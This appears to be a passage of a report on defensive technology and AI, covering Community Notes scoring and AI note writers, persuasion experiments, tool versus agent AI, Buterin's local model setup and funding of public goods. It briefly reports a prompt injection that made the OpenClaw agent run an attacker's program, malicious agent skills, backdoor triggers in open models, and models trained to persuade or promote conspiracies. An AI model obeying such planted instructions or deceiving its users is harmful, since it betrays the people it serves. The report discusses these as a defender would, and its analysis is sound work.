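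The software finds the scale that best explains who tends to agree with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right. In practice, the scale closely matches political ideology. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary.

X displays a note only if i_n is high. Suppose that μ = 0.3, that all users are equally generous, so i_u = 0, and that f_u is +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, then

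0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.40, so the note fails. The model attributes much of the first camp's enthusiasm to its viewpoint. If both camps rate the note 1, i_n = 0.7 and the note passes.

| Average rating in first camp | Average rating in second camp | i_n | f_n | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
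| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes, just |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |

The relative size of the camps doesn't affect i_n in this simplified version. If 90% of the raters belonged to the first camp, the note in the top row would have an average rating of 0.9 and would easily win a vote, but its i_n would still be 0.2.

### Why many good notes never appear

X uses the threshold of 0.40, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A note's f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several smaller tests. X refits the model every hour to ratings of about three million notes. Since November 2025, X has also been able to use a second model, the Gaussian scorer, to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has first evaluated them.

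The real model also includes penalties that pull its estimates toward zero, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model tends to attribute approval to viewpoint when either explanation would fit. Laprevotte shows that the effect on i_n is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. If a note has k ratings, and r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms, then

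i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

By this formula, a note needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40 if r̄ = 0.7, 36 if r̄ = 0.5, and 72 if r̄ = 0.45.

Many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third were rated well enough that they would pass if they received more similar ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. X displays only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

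Lowering the bar for displaying notes would help, but it would also make the system easier to manipulate. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings on eight measures are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, adding this rule to X's system would have displayed 39% more notes. One hostile established account could have suppressed 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's system. But five accounts working together could have gotten 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%.

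Goyal and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, agree with the model's estimates of note quality. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on widely rated notes. They also point out that the current model treats new users as neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, so an attacker's new accounts could look like the impartial raters whose approval matters most.

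### Do notes reduce the spread of false posts?

According to studies that Laprevotte cites, a post gets 45 to 62% fewer reshares once a note appears on it. Medical professionals judged nearly all of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines to be accurate.

The effect on misinformation as a whole is much less clear. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) points out that one research team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, then found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right, because the first is about posts that received a note and the second is about the introduction of the whole program.

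Timing and coverage can explain much of the difference between how well notes work on individual posts and how little they affect the platform. Notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note halves the engagement that remains, it reduces the post's total by only 10%. If, for illustration, one misleading post in ten gets a note, total engagement with misleading posts falls by just 1%.

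Community Notes coverage is worst on topics where the camps disagree most. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard collected posts on X that made false claims about the vote. Only 13 had a visible note, and 93.1% of the false claims went unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the posts, so they aren't a random sample. But an info defense most needs to handle claims like these, and the uncorrected posts had drawn millions of interactions.

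Notes also don't seem to change the habits of the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares people whose posts received a visible note between October 2022 and June 2024 with similar people whose posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden. It found no detectable drop in misleading posts by the corrected users, though it could have missed a small effect.

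### AI starts writing the notes

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. By mid-November, the top contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes in under three months (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the publication Indicator.

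Most of this growth came from X itself. Its Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built the system, so they have a stake in its success, but outsiders can check many of their figures against X's public data.

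The Community Writer starts with posts that users have flagged or questioned. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a visible note. Two versions of Grok, the company's general language model, then search the web and X and draft notes. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful. Other models reject weak drafts, and the software submits the best ones, labeled as AI-written. It then checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, to avoid wasting volunteers' time.

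Human raters decide which notes appear on X, and their ratings also determine how many notes an AI writer can submit. X calculates a writer's score by subtracting the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful, then dividing by the total. A writer with a score of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, and they found that no person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a visible note. But people may also be writing fewer of the notes that are displayed. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, then for every 100 notes displayed a year earlier, 186 were displayed in September, and all other writers together produced about 89 of them. Some of those writers are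 bots, so the number of notes from people probably fell by more than a tenth.

Outside researchers have tested the quality of AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker of MIT built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, left-leaning raters scored them higher by almost the same amount, and right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

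X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI could not see posts until enough users had flagged them, so its notes arrived later and received fewer ratings, which makes the comparison misleading. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language, but were also more likely to call these notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

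The researcher Renée DiResta ran into other limits when she built a bot to correct election rumors. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. The bot also can't read explanations that officials post on Facebook, though people can, so it has to wait for a journalist to repeat them. AI can supply notes faster, but even a good note won't appear unless enough people from both camps agree on it. After influencers claimed that vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged, both people and AI systems submitted corrections, but none got enough agreement.

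### Who could capture the notes?

AI writers have made Community Notes more dependent on a few operators. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted only 27 enrolled AI accounts, and DiResta found that X ran the six that dominated. X therefore writes most of the notes that readers see, and it also owns the platform and sets the rules for notes. Its owner, Elon Musk, had shared at least four of the false midterm claims that NewsGuard found, and none of those posts had a visible note.

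Public code and data offer some protection. X has published the Community Writer's software, which must follow the same submission rules as any other AI writer. Anyone can download the ratings and check how the algorithm reached a decision, so X would struggle to secretly override the result for a particular note. Outsiders have less control over what the Community Writer learns to write or which posts it selects.

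One remedy is to give people more control over the drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines "collaborative notes", in which AI writes a draft and people rate it. Buterin suggests building something like Community Notes into browsers to cover the whole internet. That would reduce X's power only if the browser's maker did not take X's place.

### Pol.is, prediction markets and scam warnings

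On pol.is, people vote on short statements and can add their own, but they can't reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports. One way to score a statement is to take the share of each group that agrees with it and multiply those shares together. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in another scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36.

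None of this needs a language model, but AI can summarize long discussions and draft compromises. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, participants preferred an AI system's statement of their group's shared views to a human mediator's 56% of the time. However, whoever runs the discussion can distort the result by framing the question, removing awkward statements or using a model whose summary leaves out a minority. The result also depends on whose votes count. An early Ethereum poll called Carbonvote weighted votes by how much of the currency each person held, so a few rich holders dominated. Buterin would instead combine several signs of membership, such as attendance at events.

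Prediction markets could benefit more from AI because most of them have too few traders. Suppose a sponsor puts $10 into a market that uses a standard automated pricing rule. If the price implies a 50% chance and a trader correctly believes the chance is 80%, the trader can expect to make about $2.78. That is too little to pay a person for an hour's research but more than enough for an AI that can do it for ten cents. Buterin hopes that AI traders will make thousands of small markets useful.

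If most of those traders run on the same few models, though, they will share the same mistakes, and the price will look like a crowd's judgment but be closer to one model's. Small markets are also cheap to manipulate. Someone also has to decide which bets won. In March 2025, the prediction market Polymarket settled bets worth about $7 million as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, though it had not. Holders of a digital token vote on Polymarket's disputed results, and one large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes in that case.

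Scam warnings are closer to cyber defense, since people agree more about fraud than about politics. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask blocks websites that appear in a database of known scams. Other tools, such as Fire, go further by helping users understand what they are about to sign. Buterin wants wallets or browsers to include this protection by default, because the people who most need it are unlikely to install it themselves.

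A list of known scams can't include one that began this morning, but AI can help detect it. In 2025 Google added a small language model to Chrome. The model runs on the user's computer and checks suspicious pages for signs of fake technical support, though Google's servers still make the final decision. Whoever controls a warning that is on by default can also use it to scare people away from a competitor or a lawful website, so users should be able to see why a page was blocked and choose another provider. Criminals can also keep changing a page until the detector misses it.

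### Is manipulation easier to train than protection?

Wei Dai thinks that last example reflects a general problem for d/acc, which is that it's easier to train AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. A developer who wants a persuasive model can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, then reward the model for changing their minds. Protection has no such simple measure, because someone who changes their mind may have been deceived or may have learned something. An AI that kept everyone's beliefs fixed would also stop good arguments from persuading them.

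He also argues that AI advances more slowly where truth is hard to check. A proof checker can reject a bad proof within seconds, so models can practice on millions of problems, but no such checker exists for claims about politics or ethics. AI might therefore become very good at influencing people long before it can help them judge what they are told.

Experiments support the first part of his argument. In a study published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In another 2025 study, a short conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments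 in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had expected facts alone to have less effect.

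The most direct test of Dai's claim came in January 2026, when Costello and another group of colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version performed much the same. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

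That last result gives defenders some advantage, because having to be honest hinders them far less than it hinders a liar. But nobody can make an attacker accept the restriction. The experiments also paid people to listen to both kinds of AI, while in ordinary life a false post reaches people who never asked for it, and a correction works only on those who see it.

Community Notes partly answers Dai because it lets developers measure protection by whether people from different camps find a correction helpful. X already trains its note writer on those ratings. But the ratings measure approval rather than truth, so a model could learn to write inaccurate notes that both camps like. The topics on which Li and Bakker's AI did well and badly also fit the second part of Dai's argument.

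A personal AI assistant could do more by checking claims as its owner reads them, without waiting for two camps to agree. The owner would then depend heavily on whoever trained the assistant, and might not notice if it began to mislead them. In the 2026 experiment, people gave higher ratings to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories than to the one that debunked them.

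## Do these defenses call for narrow tools or general models?

An assistant that checks whatever its owner reads needs a general model, while an air filter needs no AI. Buterin has written less about this difference than about how closely a person steers an AI system.

### Tools and agents

Buterin prefers "mecha suits" to autonomous agents. The term comes from the giant robots in Japanese comics, which are controlled by their pilots. In 2025 he argued that a system that regularly responds to its user would not do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to. This claim is too strong, because a careless person with a powerful tool can cause a disaster by accident. But frequent correction gives people more chances to notice a mistake.

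Buterin defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by self-sufficiency, whereas most definitions concern how many tasks a system can do. In December 2024, according to Coinlive, he described AGI as AI that, given a robot body, could continue civilization by itself if every human disappeared. He thought this captured the point where a tool that constantly relies on people becomes an independent form of life.

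In February 2026 Buterin objected to a project by a developer called Sigil, who had described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes Buterin's complaint that this meant "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, which is roughly how much an AI does before a person sees the results and can correct it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* treats this distance as his central concern. He thought a long distance mostly produced worthless content for now, but that with more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for people.

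None of this determines how general a model should be, because generality and autonomy are separate properties. A language model that answers one question about a contract is general but has almost no autonomy, while an interceptor that chases a drone by itself is narrow but highly autonomous for a few seconds.

People can also adopt tool AI without the rest of d/acc, or the rest of d/acc without tool AI. For example, a few companies could own all the AI tools in the world, or a decentralized network of defenses could rely on agents that nobody watches closely. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, published separate scenarios of the future for tool AI and d/acc.

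Keeping the distance short will be difficult because customers often pay for a long one. OpenAI advertises that its general model GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, organize a calendar, and install and test software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. A user who watched all 40 minutes would save little time.

Buterin makes exceptions too. *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a summary of a post he wrote in February 2026, describes bots that hire other bots and put down security deposits. He wants AI systems to trade with each other because otherwise they would cooperate mainly inside large companies. These bots, like the AI traders he wants in prediction markets, would be useless if a person had to approve every step. His position makes more sense as a limit on how much an unsupervised agent can affect than as a ban on agents, since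 a bot that can lose only ten dollars needs less supervision than one with access to a power grid.

### Splitting an agent into parts

Buterin mentioned the Open Agency Architecture for jobs too large for a person to direct one instruction at a time. It separates the parts of an AI "mind" that interpret information, make plans and carry them out, and different people give feedback between the parts.

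The researcher David Dalrymple proposed the architecture in December 2022, and Eric Drexler described a related "open agency model" two months later. In Dalrymple's version, AI helps build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a plan must pass a formal check against that model before anyone carries it out. In Drexler's version, which is closer to an ordinary organization, some systems propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose among them.

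Suppose a city finds a new virus in its sewage. One system summarizes the evidence and several others propose responses. Health officials choose a response. Another system then orders the tests and air filters within a fixed budget, so no single system sets the goal, makes the plan and spends the money.

These systems could all be the same general model with different instructions, so the architecture limits autonomy without requiring narrow AI. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so the critic may miss the planner's mistakes. The officials also have to understand the plans well enough to reject a bad one, or they no longer control what the system does. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for yourself may matter more as AI improves.

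### A private model on a laptop

Buterin has tried to build the kind of AI he recommends. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he described his fear that people would lose recent gains in privacy by "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". He therefore runs an open-weight model, the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, on his own laptop, which has a powerful graphics chip. It produces 90 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, and he finds anything below 50 annoying. A 122-billion-parameter version didn't fit on that laptop and produced only about 20 tokens per second on two other machines with more memory. He suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop share a computer with friends.

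Running a model at home protects privacy, but it doesn't make an agent secure. Buterin cites security researchers who got OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to download and run an attacker's program by having it summarize a malicious web page. About 15% of the add-on "skills" that one group examined contained malicious instructions. Buterin runs his own agent in a sandbox. It can read his messages and write to him, but it needs his confirmation to write to anyone else.

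He recommends the same approach for cryptocurrency wallets, perhaps with an allowance of $100 a day that needs no confirmation. For anything riskier, both the person and the model would have to approve, in the hope that they fail in different ways.

Suppose a person approves 10% of fraudulent payments and a model approves 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of the fraudulent payments get past both. If the scams that fool the model also fool the person, 5% get through, and the person adds no protection. If the person is so used to confirming payments that they approve 90% of the fraudulent ones, 4.5% get through even when the mistakes are independent. The method works best when confirmations are rare enough that people still read them, which is a good reason for the daily allowance.

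Buterin's local model could transcribe, summarize and translate, and it wrote a working flashcard app on the first attempt. It failed when he asked it for cryptographic code in Vyper, a language for Ethereum programs. He repeatedly asked it to fix its mistakes and tried to write the code himself, then gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on the first try. He concluded that local AI was "far from powerful enough" for many of his most important tasks.

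Buterin's compromise is to put the local model in charge and let it consult a stronger remote one. The local model would remove private details from each question. Zero-knowledge payments would stop the provider from linking one question to the next, and a network of relays would hide the user's internet address. Secure hardware in the data center could keep the operator from reading the question, though Buterin warns researchers often break such hardware. Encryption that lets a computer run a model on data it can't read would be safer, but it is so slow that any model practical to run that way would also run at home.

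This compromise protects the user's secrets better than the user's independence. If the provider closes the account, the hard tasks stop.

### Sanctuary technology

In March 2026 Buterin began using the term "sanctuary technologies" for free, open-source tools that help people live, work and cooperate despite outside pressure. He wanted to prevent the winner of any power struggle from having "total victory". According to Blockchain Commons, his examples include Starlink, the messaging app Signal, Community Notes and open-weight language models that people run themselves. Ten days later, the Ethereum Foundation published a 38-page mandate with similar aims, including a "walkaway test" of whether Ethereum could keep working without the foundation.

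Blockchain Commons supports the goal but objects to some of the examples, because Starlink has a single owner and Signal requires a phone number. It wants a technology to be independent by design, without relying on its owner's good intentions.

A local model does fairly well by that standard. Nobody can take back a file that millions of people have downloaded, and the model works without an internet connection. But the next version depends on a company that may stop publishing its models, and the chips come from a few manufacturers. The developer could also have trained the model to act against its user when given a secret trigger. Buterin lists this danger and points out that almost all "open" models publish their weights but not everything needed to reproduce them, so a person who owns a copy may have no practical way to find out what it will do.

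Buterin hopes local models will make "don't trust; verify everything" practical by auditing programs before the user runs them, checking what transactions really do, and explaining other people's formal proofs. Even a weak model could help, because scams often contain something obviously wrong. But the model that couldn't write his cryptographic code may also miss a subtle flaw in someone else's, especially if an attacker used a better model to hide it. A formal proof is safer because the model only has to explain what the proof covers.

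### From better tools to a merger

Buterin doesn't expect ordinary tools to be enough forever. He thinks someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group with powerful computers from doing so. In his view, no group of humans "using tools with their hands" could compete with it.

He also doubts that people could stay in charge of it. He compares the machine's position to that of an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release. In *Star Trek*, people command intelligent computers, but he considers this arrangement unstable because societies that let the machines decide would outperform the others. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent machines look after people very well, but he thinks the people are essentially pets.

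His alternative is to tighten the feedback loop between person and machine until the two are hard to separate. It begins with software such as image editors that let an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Virtual reality, sensors that read signals from muscles, and brain–computer interfaces would then make communication faster. Later steps include improving the brain through biology and possibly uploading minds to computers. He calls uploading "the ultimate d/acc for physical security", since people could protect themselves with backups. But an uploaded mind would need extremely good cyber defense, because an intruder might copy or change it.

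Buterin also argues that if people contribute at each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the planning to a machine whose values may differ from theirs.

A faster connection may not keep people in control, though. Buterin expects brain–computer interfaces to reduce the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. But the person still has to think, and people need about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light. In that time, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster could do about four minutes' worth of human thinking. Buterin has also mentioned machines that are a million times faster, which could do nearly three days' worth.

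The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister raised a similar problem in 2024. They estimated that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second, even in demanding tasks, and predicted that a brain implant would not be much faster than talking. Results from medical implants are consistent with that prediction. In two 2023 studies, people who had lost the ability to speak communicated through implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, a large gain for them but about half the speed of normal conversation.

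Buterin's argument about competition also counts against the merger. If a society that insists on human control falls behind, a combined mind that waits for its human half should too. In chess, for example, two amateurs working with three computers won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Uploading might avoid this problem by speeding up the human half, but it is by far the most speculative part of the plan.

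Nielsen draws a more hopeful lesson from chess. Computers play far better than people, yet people still run the game and hold the world championship because the organizers don't let computers enter. This suggests that rules can preserve a place for people even where machines are better, if everyone important accepts the rules. But states and companies have more reason to break such rules than chess players do.

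Nielsen's main objection to the merger is that technology gives power to the people who make it. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work on brain–computer interfaces, because these devices could read and write people's minds. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of people can modify open-source software in practice. Even Nielsen, who could in principle rewrite a web browser, is "stuck with what I'm given". The problem would be much worse with a device that affects what its user thinks. A superintelligence might rewrite the software for anyone who asked, but Nielsen expects this to help only partly, because describing exactly what you want is a skill.

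The early steps are easier to defend than the end goal, because an editing tool that lets a person correct an AI's work is useful even if no one ever connects a computer to a healthy brain.

### Which defenses need which kind of AI?

Buterin groups his defenses by what they protect, so the classification below is this report's own judgment. It is based on how each defense works today or how its developers plan for it to work. "Autonomy" means how much the AI must do without a person's approval.

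| Defense | Kind of AI | How easily people can check the output | Autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and masks | None | Clean air is easy to measure; health benefits need trials | None |
| Batteries, wells and stored food | None | Easy, with a practice run | None |
| Design of proteins for vaccines and tests | Narrow tool | Slow, because it takes laboratory work and often trials | Low |
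| Screening of DNA orders | Narrow tool | Easy for known threats, hard for new ones | Low |
| Scanning public reports for outbreaks | General model | Slow, because someone has to investigate locally | Moderate |
| Secure chips, login keys and sandboxes | None | Takes experts | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None | Very easy, because a program checks each proof | None |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | General model | Easy for a flaw, harder for a repair | High |
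| Formal verification | General model | Very easy for the proof, hard for the specification | High, but in a closed system |
| Choosing which Community Notes to show | None | Easy to rerun, hard to compare with the truth | None |
| Writing Community Notes | General model | Hard, because raters may disagree | Moderate |
| Trading in small prediction markets | General model | Easy once the event has happened | High |
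| Warnings about scams | Narrow tool | Often clear only after someone loses money | Low |
| A personal assistant that checks claims | General model | Hard | Moderate |

Several of these entries are debatable. DNA screening, for example, is mostly a database search, so "none" would be reasonable. It appears as a narrow tool because a simple comparison can miss dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned.

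Protein design software is narrow, but a general model can decide which design program to run and interpret the results. A narrow program can detect outbreaks by sorting news reports, and such programs existed before modern language models. But they are most likely to miss unusual stories, which matter most.

Chrome checks for scams with a small language model, which could in principle do other things. It counts as narrow because Google uses it for one task. The Community Notes algorithm is far less capable than a modern AI system, though some people would call it machine learning.

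The autonomy column is also partly guesswork. A programmer could ask a model about one file at a time, but no one could search millions of lines of code that way. A proof-writing system may try thousands of approaches without supervision, which is fairly safe if it can only send proofs to a checker. High autonomy therefore doesn't require broad access to the world.

General models matter most in the two digital domains. In the physical and biological ones, they could help researchers and planners, but most of the finished defenses would work without them.

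### Why general models lead in code and mathematics

There is a good case for using narrow tools wherever they are strong enough. A program that only recognizes fake websites can often run on a phone, and it can't send money or rewrite files unless somebody connects it to systems that can. Developers can also test it more thoroughly than a general model, because they know its job. A narrow tool can even be the best in its field, as in protein design.

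In mathematics, however, general models have overtaken specialized systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English.

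OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. FrontierMath grades final answers rather than proofs, but the same skills help with both. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the leading models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, another general model, scored 167.

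These scores only compare general models with each other, so a narrow system might still do better. But breadth probably helps in security, because finding a flaw may require reading code in several languages, understanding the documentation and guessing what the programmer intended. The teams in DARPA's contest built specialized systems that combined general models with older tools such as fuzzing. This is probably the best way to use general models in most defenses, since the surrounding software can limit what the model does and check its work.

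### Work that is hard to check

High test scores may be weak evidence about the rest of the table. Benchmarks usually contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for particular tests, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They instead gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

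A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so one AI may be unreliable at checking another.

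Epoch is one research group, and its tasks may not resemble those of a hospital or an election office. Still, its results fit with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work. They also fit Wei Dai's argument that AI advances more slowly where truth is hard to check.

This supports Buterin's preference for tools. Work that is 82% as good as it should be can be very useful to an expert who finishes it, but dangerous if an agent acts on it immediately. The expert still has to find the other 18%, and Epoch's results don't show how much time the expert would save overall.

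Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses against the risks of AI and think resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, see AI very differently from Buterin. He calls it a new type of mind, while their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species. But both views support many of the defenses in the table that need no AI, because stored food and clean air are useful whichever view is right.

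Tools that work with people also have wider support. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans neglects ways to improve human cooperation and tends to concentrate power in an "engineering elite". This objection doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent.

### What defenders give up by using general models

A general model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The version of GPT-6 Astra that did well in mathematics also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can attack software. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but defenders and criminals often make the same request when they want a model to look for a flaw.

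Narrow tools don't remove this problem. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it suggested about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But a narrow tool does limit the range of harm. The drug model couldn't also break into a laboratory or write a convincing email to its staff, while a general model might help with all three.

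The other drawback is that d/acc may help fund the AI progress that worries its supporters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of Anthropic's latest public model as $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, a security review in which the model reads 200 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $2,000. One review makes no difference to Anthropic's plans. But if attackers keep getting better models, every organization may have to repeat the review with each new release, and defense would become a permanent source of income for the companies building more powerful AI.

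The usual reply is that those companies will build the models anyway, so defenders gain nothing by refusing to use them. Buterin is uneasy with this kind of reasoning, such as the argument that working on AGI is acceptable because someone else would do the same thing two months later. But buying a security review is different from training a new model. Most customers want AI for other purposes, so a boycott by defenders would probably delay AI very little and leave a lot of software easier to attack. The reply is much weaker when a company uses defense to justify training a model more powerful than any that exists, because then the defensive project itself creates the new danger.

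Defenders can also use open-weight models without paying the leading companies. These models suit translation, scam warnings and other tasks that a laptop can handle. For harder tasks, defenders would have to accept weaker results or rent powerful computers, and that spending also supports the AI industry. Attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards.

The best way to reduce the dependence is to use powerful AI to make defenses that don't need it afterward. A test strip can use a protein that AI designed, and a program keeps the repairs AI made to it. A bank that pays for a general model to help prove its payment software correct can cancel the subscription and keep the software and the proof, at least until it changes the code. But scam detection and note writing need a working model every day because new scams and rumors keep appearing.

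## Who builds and pays for defensive technology?

Somebody has to pay for defenses such as a model that checks for new scams every day, air filters, software repairs and vaccine trials. Markets supply some defenses well enough. For example, a company that buys hardware login keys gets most of the benefit itself, so other companies can sell them at a profit. But many of the defenses in d/acc are *public goods*, which help people whether or not they pay, and markets tend to supply too little of them. Suppose a café owner can run an air filter for $500 a year. It saves the owner $200 in sick days and saves customers and the people they would have infected $1,000. The total benefit is $1,200, but the owner loses $300 by installing the filter.

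Buterin's other conditions make it even harder to earn money. Companies usually recover the cost of research by controlling something, such as a patent, a secret recipe or a service that customers can't easily leave. If a vaccine is open-source, a competitor who did none of the research can make and sell it. If a network has no central operator, nobody can charge for access.

### Nielsen's question

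The 2023 essay encouraged developers to build profitable things but to choose them more carefully. Nielsen thought this mostly appealed to people's values, when the problem was incentives. He asked, "How does the market need to be modified, exactly?" and mentioned a price on carbon as the kind of change he meant. His main example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if those companies had made ten times the profit.

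That remedy conflicts with Buterin's preference for open recipes, because vaccine makers earn large profits through patents and secrecy. A government could satisfy both men by paying a large prize for a working vaccine on condition that its recipe is public, but someone would have to persuade the government to do this before the next pandemic.

Buterin argued in 2025 that d/acc needs much better ways to fund public goods, because avoiding central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He said that several groups with grants from his fund Balvi were building successful businesses on open-source work, but that other important projects would need continuing support. He also conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain–computer interfaces, were proprietary.

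This explains who might pay people to build open projects, but it does less to make safety profitable for an ordinary company, which is what Nielsen had asked about. Buterin's proposals on legal liability come closer to doing that because they would make carelessness expensive.

### A windfall from a joke

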